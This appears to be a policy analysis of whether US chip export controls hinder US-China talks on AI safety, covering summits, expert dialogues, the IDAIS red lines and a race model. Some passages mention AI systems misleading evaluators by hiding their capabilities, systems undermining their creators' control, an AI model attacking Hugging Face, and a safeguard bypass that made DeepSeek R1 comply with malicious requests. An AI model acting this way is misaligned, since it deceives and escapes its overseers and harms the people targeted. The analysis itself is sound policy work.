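Trump was due in Shenzhen for the next summit, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting on 18 and 19 November. At a dinner in New York the week before, Bessent said AI would be a priority there. He hoped the two countries would set up a channel to warn each other of risks and would exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026). Sheehan had recommended a similar exchange of standards.

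At the same time, pressure for tighter controls was rising in Washington, partly because of a scandal at Nvidia that had led its chief executive to resign. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that technical discussions were still scheduled to take place before the presidents met. MacCarthy disagreed with some commentators who thought these developments would end any hope of safety talks. He opposes the controls, so he had no reason to play down the harm they might do to diplomacy.

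On 16 November BIS filed its rule on remote access. This was a serious restriction. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that the kind of source the rule targets would supply almost a third of the advanced computing power available to China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

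Beijing protested the next day. Guo said the rule "runs counter to the consensus" between the two countries. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce, which had announced the AI dialogue in September, threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for talks to settle the dispute.

China had an easy way to retaliate. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and Beijing keeps exporting critical minerals. After Busan, China had suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for chips and weapons. The suspension ran only until 27 November, so Beijing could bring back the ban by letting the suspension expire.

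The presidents still met and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure it "always remains under human control". In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account doesn't mention the chip rule, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved.

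After his return, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement, but Bessent said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major" military operations. Under the narrower version, a drone could still choose its own target once a person had ordered the operation.

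Xinhua reported that Xi spoke about human control in general, and its account mentions no military agreement. Trump spoke of guardrails but gave no details, and on the day of the meeting he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At best, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that one participant has described inconsistently. The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower, but both governments published it.

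It is unclear whether the technical talks took place. Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November, and Stan was still expecting one in summit week. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published in the Chinese magazine Caixin five days after the summit, Abiri (2026) says only that the next dialogue had been set for November. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December.

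The lack of an announcement may be meaningful, since the Ministry of Commerce disclosed the September session within four days. Officials could have met quietly, covered the subject in the presidents' meeting, or postponed the session for reasons unrelated to chips. But if Beijing cancelled the session because of the new rule, the rule did harm official talks, even though the pictures from Shenzhen looked friendly.

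A working session is a better test of the controls' effect on talks than a summit. Xi was unlikely to cancel over one regulation, because he was hosting APEC and wanted it to succeed, and he had tariffs, Taiwan and the trade truce to discuss with Trump. Beijing could much more easily have dropped a meeting of experts on model testing, or sent people with instructions to say little, as McGuire believes it did in Geneva.

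Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, and in the same interview he welcomed the curbs on remote access. Beijing also kept the two issues separate that week. Its ministries protested against the rule, but Xinhua's report on the summit did not mention it. Both governments seem to have found it useful to keep the dispute away from the presidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts nevertheless saw the curbs as a threat to the fragile détente, so they may still damage relations.

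### Tightenings and meetings

Setting each major tightening beside the next meeting of the two presidents gives this record:

| US tightening | Next meeting of the presidents | Time between | Result on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first chip rule | Bali, 14 November 2022 | 38 days | None announced |
| 17 October 2023: wider chip rule | Near San Francisco, 15 November 2023 | 29 days | Agreement to hold talks, leading to Geneva |
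| 2 December 2024: equipment and memory | Busan, 30 October 2025 | 11 months | No talks announced |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule, Zhipu listed | Busan | 9 months | No talks announced |
| April 2025: H20 sales stopped | Busan | 6 months | No talks announced |
| September 2025: subsidiaries of listed companies | Busan | 1 month | No talks announced; US delayed the rule |
| 16 November 2026: remote access | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 days | Understanding on military AI, by Bessent's account; no technical session announced |

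Four of the seven tightenings came within about five weeks of a meeting between the presidents, and all of those meetings went ahead. Chip controls therefore do not make official contact impossible. The long intervals in the middle of the table are weak evidence of the controls' effect, because Trump took office during the first and did not want a safety dialogue.

However, attending a meeting does not show that it achieved much, and the table leaves out meetings that did not closely follow a tightening. Geneva and the nuclear statement both came between October 2023 and December 2024, when BIS issued no chip rule on the scale of those in the table. The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026 came after the United States had loosened the controls by allowing H200 sales. So the first official session, the only joint text, the new dialogue and the incident channel all date from calmer periods.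 The two meetings that addressed AI risk soon after a tightening produced a promise to talk and the understanding that Bessent described.

That pattern could arise because tightening makes talks less productive. It could also arise because governments avoid issuing tough rules while they are negotiating, in which case plans for a summit cause the lull in rule-making, rather than the lull causing the summit's success. The Biden administration published its December 2024 package after the Lima meeting, and under the truce Washington was supposed to hold back new curbs altogether. Mythos also appeared during the quiet months of 2026 and would have made an agreement more likely under any chip policy.

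Half a dozen meetings are too few for any statistical method to separate these explanations, and the record doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. Beijing might have sent engineers to Geneva, and the two countries might now be comparing test results. Or Chinese officials might have seen even less reason to attend, with no grievance to press and no American lead to worry about.

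On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, on its export blacklist, less than a week after Trump and Xi parted. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which will provide the next evidence of how the controls affect talks. They will probably have to divide their time between AI and the future of the trade truce.

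## Do unofficial dialogues still work under the controls?

Chinese and American experts have kept meeting unofficially since the chip controls began, and they still produce joint statements and proposals. Some Chinese participants say that new US restrictions make the meetings harder. The meetings' influence on governments is less clear, because the evidence for their best-known success comes mostly from participants.

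### What experts can do that officials can't

Diplomats call these meetings Track II, to distinguish them from official (Track I) talks. The participants are scholars, scientists, company staff and former officials. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, uses "Track 1.5" for unofficial talks that some serving officials join.

If a diplomat suggests a limit on military AI, the other government may treat it as an offer, but both governments can ignore the same suggestion from a professor. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one of these dialogues, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that this gives governments "total deniability". He also said that officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question.

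Participants can pass ideas to officials by briefing them, publishing papers or taking government jobs. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries, expertise in testing AI models and official authority often belong to different people. In Washington, no single agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for diplomacy about it. An idea could therefore persuade the experts in a dialogue without reaching an official responsible for adopting it.

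### Five meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in October 2023. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far.

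| Meeting | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ditchley, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI risks |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines that AI systems should not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
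| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. Without this last rule, a system could pass tests for the first four by hiding what it can do.

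The statement puts the burden of proof on developers. It also calls for governments to register large training runs, and for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But words such as "unduly" and "serious" leave a lot to interpretation. When an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had the authority to rule whether it had crossed the line on cyberattacks.

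The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, now on the Entity List, co-hosted that meeting. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That account comes from FAR.AI, the American research organisation whose project ran the event.

In Venice, the scientists asked governments to keep AI safety separate from their wider rivalry. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) suggests that countries could eventually check each other's claims with audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The export controls could make it much harder to agree on the chip mechanisms, because Chinese regulators, already wary of Nvidia's H20, might see monitoring mechanisms in American chips as a way to enforce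 export rules or to spy.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the scientists' earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while their statement from the Shanghai meeting said that some current systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Fu Ying signed the Shanghai statement, as did researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

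The London statement is the most practical of the five. Its full text, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that within a year people with very few resources will gain some hacking abilities that only states used to have. It recommends that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking skill that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. It calls for a legal agreement to set these rules, on the grounds that voluntary promises are not enough.

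The statement recommends that developers of open-weight models remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from their training data. This applies especially to Chinese developers, who make the best of these models. But testing whether such filtering works can require some of the most compute-heavy safety research. The controls may therefore have been a bigger obstacle to Chinese laboratories carrying out the recommendation than to Chinese scientists signing it.

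All five meetings took place after the first chip rule of October 2022, so the controls did not make this kind of dialogue impossible. The series has no earlier record for comparison, so we cannot tell whether it would have grown faster without the controls.

### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The other main channel began before the controls. In July 2019, staff of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached Fu Ying at a conference in Beijing about a dialogue on AI and national security. Fu chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and the two institutions held the first round that October with money from the Minderoo Foundation, Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's charity.

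The U.S.-China Dialogue on AI had held 14 rounds by June 2026, or about one every six months, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The twelfth took place in Munich in February 2025. The next, in Dubai that November, had more than 30 participants, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 40 attended the fourteenth, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). These figures show no sign that the dialogue is shrinking or meeting less often, as would be expected if the controls were slowly ending it.

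Participants in the dialogue described their methods in a public discussion, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak more freely. Before the early meetings, each side wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said these memos weakened the dangerous argument that military AI should be rushed into use because the other side did not understand the risks and would cut corners anyway.

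They also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without revealing which country the system belonged to. At some meetings, Chinese and American experts played on the same team and tried to stop the accident from escalating. By proposing scenarios, each side also showed the other what it feared most.

The main published product is a glossary. Brookings (2024) released the first terms on 30 August 2024, then added nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The nine came out of the twelfth round, where the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Each side writes its own definitions, so publishing a term doesn't mean they agree on its definition. Dong Ting of CISS said even the differences were useful. When the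 group discussed "meaningful human control", for example, the point was to learn why each side understood it differently.

That is slow progress for six years of work, though Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, pointed out that the five main nuclear powers took ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms. Members of both delegations also co-wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Brookings.

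Several smaller channels operate alongside these two. Experts met in Thailand a week after the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from a dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, where participants discussed semiconductors directly and wrote joint recommendations. Trump and Xi settled their trade truce during the same four days. In August 2026 Chinese officials joined American participants in Beijing for a third round of Track 1.5 talks, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) also records four meetings between CISS and European experts in 2024 and 2025.

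### What participants say the controls do

Xiao Qian gave the most direct testimony in the January 2025 discussion, saying that dialogues "sometimes" became harder to hold as more sanctions came out, though the teams kept working. Xiao thought the dialogue had achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. "Sanctions" covers more than chip rules, and Xiao did not name a meeting that a restriction had stopped.

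In September 2026 Xiao wrote that the main obstacles were political rather than technical, and asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao was writing about official talks, which experts can't hold on their governments' behalf. The Americans put less weight on the controls. When Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, asked about obstacles to their dialogue, Edelman described mistrust and changes in the overall relationship and didn't mention chips.

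The twelfth round is a small test of whether the dialogue can continue under new controls. On 10 January 2025 Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, announced that the round would take place in Munich in February. Later in January, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule and put Zhipu on the Entity List. The round went ahead anyway, and the two sides defined their nine terms. The controls may still have made people more guarded, though that would not be visible in a list of meetings. The Dubai round came nine months later, a longer gap than average, but that period included the tariff war as well as the halt to H20 sales.

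Graylin and colleagues provide evidence from a wider group. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. They most often asked for removal from US lists, which they saw as an easy and visible way for the US to show goodwill. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. The request did not include Huawei, because it had accepted that its listing was permanent.

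Tariffs may have dropped down the list because of the trade truce, so the change doesn't prove that anger about chips had grown. Graylin also ranked the requests by how often and how strongly people made them to him, but gave no numbers.

His contacts were willing to cooperate but did not trust the United States to honour agreements, and they complained that AI diplomacy had no Henry Kissinger, someone with standing in both capitals. Their distrust may be more damaging to Track II, because an expert who expects Washington to break a deal has less reason to spend years working out its details. Repeated changes to the chip rules could add to the distrust, although Chinese participants would have other reasons for it, including the change of administration.

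The grievances had not stopped people from developing detailed proposals. Several contacts supported an international standard for safety tests without Graylin raising the idea. Participants in one conference session proposed a common vocabulary for AI incidents, modelled on a 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid accidents at sea.

### Looking for common ground in documents

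Researchers can also look for promising topics without relying on people who attend dialogues. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents collected from both countries in April 2024, including laws, standards and other government policies, company white papers, and reports accompanying new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people.

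Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of policy it discussed. Two of them then independently rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

The researchers found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on telling users enough about AI systems, which both an American risk-management framework and China's chatbot standard address. The researchers also found overlap on making systems reliable, involving many groups in governance, and using AI itself to improve safety.

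The ratings are less precise than they look. The study did not calculate how often its readers agreed, and it used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. Documents can also use similar words for different aims, as the breadth of anquan shows.

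The 2026 dialogues focused on more dangerous subjects than transparency. The Munich round in February covered loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. The London meeting covered hacking and biology. Experts may find transparency easier to agree on, but they apparently consider it less urgent. The study doesn't show whether the chip controls made any topic easier or harder to discuss, because it didn't compare documents from before and after a rule.

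### From a conference table to Lima

The strongest claim of Track II influence concerns the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had included AI and nuclear weapons in their first scenarios and found that both sides wanted people to control launch decisions. In April 2024, before the official talks in Geneva, Brookings published a paper that offered the dialogue's findings to both governments. The glossary followed in August, and the presidents issued their statement 11 weeks later.

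Two months after that, Kahl said the presidents had endorsed a principle that the Track II participants agreed on, but he did not say the dialogue had caused the presidents' statement. Forrest, the dialogue's funder, went further and seemed to credit the glossary. Concordia AI instead traces the statement to the Geneva session. Hass called that session "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. If he is right, the experts' preparatory work didn't help the diplomats much that day.

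The idea may also have passed from the US government to the dialogue. The Pentagon had included human control over nuclear launch decisions in its Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022, when Kahl was its head of policy, so Washington didn't need Track II to come up with the principle. The dialogue might have helped more by showing Chinese experts that the Americans meant it, or American officials that Beijing might agree.

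No published memo, draft or negotiator's account shows anyone taking the wording of the official nuclear statement from the experts' dialogue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that Track II statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing informed later official negotiations, but that doesn't show where the nuclear statement came from.

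The idea later returned to Track II, where the Dubai round used the Lima statement as a starting point for discussing AI and nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in Xiao and colleagues, suggests extending the statement to other powerful strategic weapons and letting unofficial dialogues work out which ones.

The IDAIS dialogues may have helped spread the idea of red lines in China. Four months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed yellow and red lines for AI, and the lab's 2025 framework applied them to most of the dangers in the IDAIS statement. CnAISDA's launch document of February 2025 called for early-warning thresholds, as the Venice statement had five months earlier. Yao helped found both IDAIS and CnAISDA, so he could have carried the idea from one to the other. But it may also have come from Western AI companies, which were already using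 similar thresholds, and neither Chinese document is law.

Xi Jinping's own remarks are even harder to explain. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that in July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". DigiChina calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but says it is unclear whether he shares foreign researchers' concerns about alignment. A leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo in Shanghai that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

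Scientists from the IDAIS circle had access to senior Chinese officials. Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, in July 2025, but the official account of the meeting doesn't specify which risks they discussed. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese expert, had briefed Politburo members on AI in April 2025, and in July he warned publicly that AI could escape human control by improving itself. Xi could have heard the same warning from Chinese advisers without any foreign dialogue.

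### Who accepts the invitation

People who attend these meetings already think talking is worthwhile. Four founders who were alarmed about AI in 2023 were still signing statements together in 2026, so their cooperation survived the controls. But this is weak evidence about researchers or officials who were never interested, or who stopped coming because they feared trouble with their own government.

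Agreement among dialogue participants may overstate how much their companies and governments would accept. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams spent much of their last two known rounds on loss of control, but Graylin found that the subject was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. He thought Chinese authorities would be more receptive to proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists.

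Much of the writing about Track II also comes from people who organise it. Fynn Heide co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running such events, and now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Siddiqui worked there too. Their experience makes them well informed but also gives them reasons to think the meetings matter.

The most likely harm from the controls is that invited people stay away, which attendance lists would not show. The organisers know who declined, and sometimes why. If refusals from Chinese companies and institutes rose after each new listing or chip rule, and refusals from Europeans did not, that would support Xiao's account. Neither IDAIS nor the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue appears to have published records of refusals, or to have announced a meeting since the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Brookings'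 *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a public discussion of the official talks for 23 November.

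## Would tighter controls make an agreement on catastrophic risk more likely or less?

The effect of tighter controls depends on what the two governments would be agreeing to. Chip controls did not stop Washington and Beijing from promising to warn each other about AI incidents, and tighter controls probably wouldn't prevent similar promises in future. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would be much harder, because each country would have to give up something it wants. There is little evidence that more pressure would make such an agreement more likely.

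Some experts want to widen the American lead until Beijing needs an agreement. Others want to ease the controls so that Beijing can trust one, and a few would offer relief from US restrictions in exchange for safety measures.

### Pressure

McGuire makes the fullest case for pressure. His argument has five steps:

1. Beijing cares more about catching up with the United States in AI than about terrorists or criminals getting hold of dangerous models.
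2. As long as it thinks it can catch up, it will not accept limits that would keep it behind.
3. Much tighter controls could widen the American lead from about eight months, his estimate in spring 2026, to 18 or 24 months.
4. Faced with a large and growing gap, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and would want an agreement that put even modest limits on it.
5. Beijing would keep to the agreement because it would fear that superior American models would help Washington detect cheating, and that Washington would retaliate.

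McGuire would still talk to Beijing in the meantime, but only about safety. He rejects both loosening the controls in the hope that a stronger China behaves well and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. By the time Xi visited Washington in September, warnings from American AI companies about loss of control had led to calls for a deal. Writing again during the visit, McGuire judged a deal "extremely unlikely today" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*.

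Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *2028* (2026), a policy paper it published while Trump was in Beijing in May. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by blocking smuggled and rented chips and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the American advantage is large. It also wants a big lead because it thinks that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

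Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. It sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap Chinese open-weight models. In the 2028 scenario it prefers, Chinese AI companies have almost no customers outside a few autocracies. This interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

There is better evidence on the safeguards of Chinese models than on the effects of a close race. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This is a good reason to care how safe the leading models are, but it doesn't show that any company tested less because a foreign rival was close behind.

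The third step, the wider lead, is doubtful because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier through four years of controls. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington can't indefinitely keep China from getting more computing power. It adds that ten times as much compute improves a model by much less than a factor of ten, so even a huge advantage in chips might produce only a modest lead.

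McGuire and Anthropic reply that the gap has stayed small because the controls have many loopholes. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it closed them. It also argues that clever methods can't replace chips for long, since researchers need chips to discover those methods. This reply is reasonable, and the November 2026 rule on remote access will partly test it. But McGuire doesn't show how he arrived at his forecast of 18 to 24 months.

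China might refuse an agreement even if the United States had a wide lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He still thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to "throttle" China, and use the threat to get a deal that binds both countries. Such a deal requires the United States to give up some of the advantage it has just gained.

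McGuire's own account of Chinese distrust of arms control adds to the doubt. A government that blames Soviet decline partly on concessions to Washington might be least willing to negotiate when it is weakest. McGuire could answer that the agreement he has in mind would limit the United States, so Beijing would gain something rather than concede it.

McGuire explains why China would want limits on American AI, but not why the United States would accept them with a two-year lead. American leaders might accept them because they feared losing control of their own systems. That fear would then be their main reason for signing, and they could have it with a lead of any size.

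The fifth step also depends on a future change, because McGuire says no agreement could be verified today. A better model might help American intelligence agencies analyse satellite images or intercepted messages, but it would not by itself reveal what is running inside a Chinese data centre, whereas chips with built-in monitoring might. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation especially badly if that kind of verification turns out to be useful. If Chinese laboratories had to rely on Huawei chips, Washington would learn very little about those laboratories from monitoring built into Nvidia's chips.

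Some evidence supports a weaker version of McGuire's claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Bessent had an obvious reason to present the talks as a result of American strength. Even if he was right, Beijing agreed to talk when it was only months behind, so this doesn't show that it would concede more if it were years behind.

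### Trust

Critics of the controls also think a large American lead would frighten Beijing, but they expect fear to make Beijing less cooperative. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong (2026) describes a paradox in which each country seeks safety through technological advantage and both end up less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which measures that one country considers defensive look threatening to the other, which responds in kind.

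Paul Triolo makes a more alarming argument in The Cairo Review in 2025. He argues that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that the controls persuade Beijing that the United States wants to reach human-level AI first and use it to dominate. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to succeeding, he argues, it might attack their data centres or act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Triolo therefore thinks the race could be most dangerous when the United States has the wide lead that McGuire hopes will persuade Beijing to negotiate.

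Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, worry less about war than about safety talks becoming another form of containment. They argue that if American negotiators pressed China to restrict open-weight models, Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. That suspicion would be understandable, because the chip controls are openly meant to limit what Chinese companies can build, and a safety agreement could also limit it.

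MacCarthy also thinks the controls are becoming less effective. He writes that Chinese officials don't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time, and that the controls only help these officials push companies towards Huawei. As Chinese chips improve, a threat to withhold Nvidia's would lose its force.

However, China began seeking self-sufficiency well before October 2022. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 industrial plan and the state's main chip investment fund came years earlier. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell in 2026, so looser controls might not slow Huawei's progress much. Critics can answer that Beijing learned to distrust American suppliers because of US sanctions since 2018, and that one year of looser controls would not have restored its trust.

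Cai is more cautious than MacCarthy about the economics. In a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai says that pressure can force a country to innovate but that this is "not automatic". Cai expects higher costs first, then a push for substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. If Chinese companies just duplicate each other's work, the controls could entrench the gap.

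The controls could therefore slow China now but make it more independent later, and the better policy depends partly on when AI becomes most dangerous. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which would make a short delay very valuable. Ding thinks AI will take a decade or more to change economies and armies, which would make an independent Chinese chip industry the bigger worry. The speed of AI progress in 2026 supports Anthropic's forecast for the technology itself, and AI could make hacking or biological weapons more dangerous before whole economies adapt to it.

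Loosening the controls hasn't yet built much trust. In 2025 Triolo proposed easing the rules on chips for inference as a confidence-building measure. The Trump administration soon allowed sales of the H20, which is suited to inference, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it and no safety talks followed. This was a poor test of Triolo's idea, because Washington presented the sales as a business decision and didn't link them to safety. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University reports that the conditions Washington later attached to H200 sales worsened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

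Tighter controls have not ended the talks either. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States "correct its wrong practices", but said in the same statement that it hoped the US would make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Shenzhen summit also went ahead in November despite the remote-access rule. Triolo had predicted that American policy would keep blocking progress on an international safety regime. The two governments have since agreed to set up an incident channel, a small step that counts against that prediction.

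Distrust could hinder inspections more than it hinders meetings. Cai says China can support common test formats, but would not accept one country's results as an international standard or let evaluators use safety as a pretext for intrusive audits of a model's weights, training data or core engineering. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would probably need outsiders to check at least some of those things. Cai doesn't say Beijing would allow such checks if the United States dropped its controls, and Beijing might refuse them anyway to protect commercial and military secrets.

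Most supporters of dialogue have modest aims. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow projects such as parallel exercises on AI accidents. Such projects need much less trust than a treaty and don't require the United States to change its chip policy first.

### Gap and enmity in a race model

The pressure argument is mostly about the size of the American lead, and the trust argument is mostly about hostility. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that includes both factors.

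In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

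Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the follower must set its safety slightly below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

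| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

If tighter controls widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 and leave enmity unchanged, the chance of disaster falls from 40 to 20 percent. If they also double enmity, the chance rises from 40 to 60 percent. The two effects cancel out when enmity grows by the same proportion as the gap, which in this case is a third.

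McGuire's forecast does well by this standard. Extending the lead from 8 months to 18 would multiply the gap by 2.25, so enmity would have to more than double to cancel the benefit. If the controls extended the lead only to 10 months, a 25 percent rise in enmity would be enough. Both calculations treat months as the model's units of capability, which is a rough assumption. In the model, the worst policy is one that angers Beijing without slowing it much, and that is a realistic danger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares strict enforcement of the controls with a more transactional approach to China, and considers a path between the two more likely than either.

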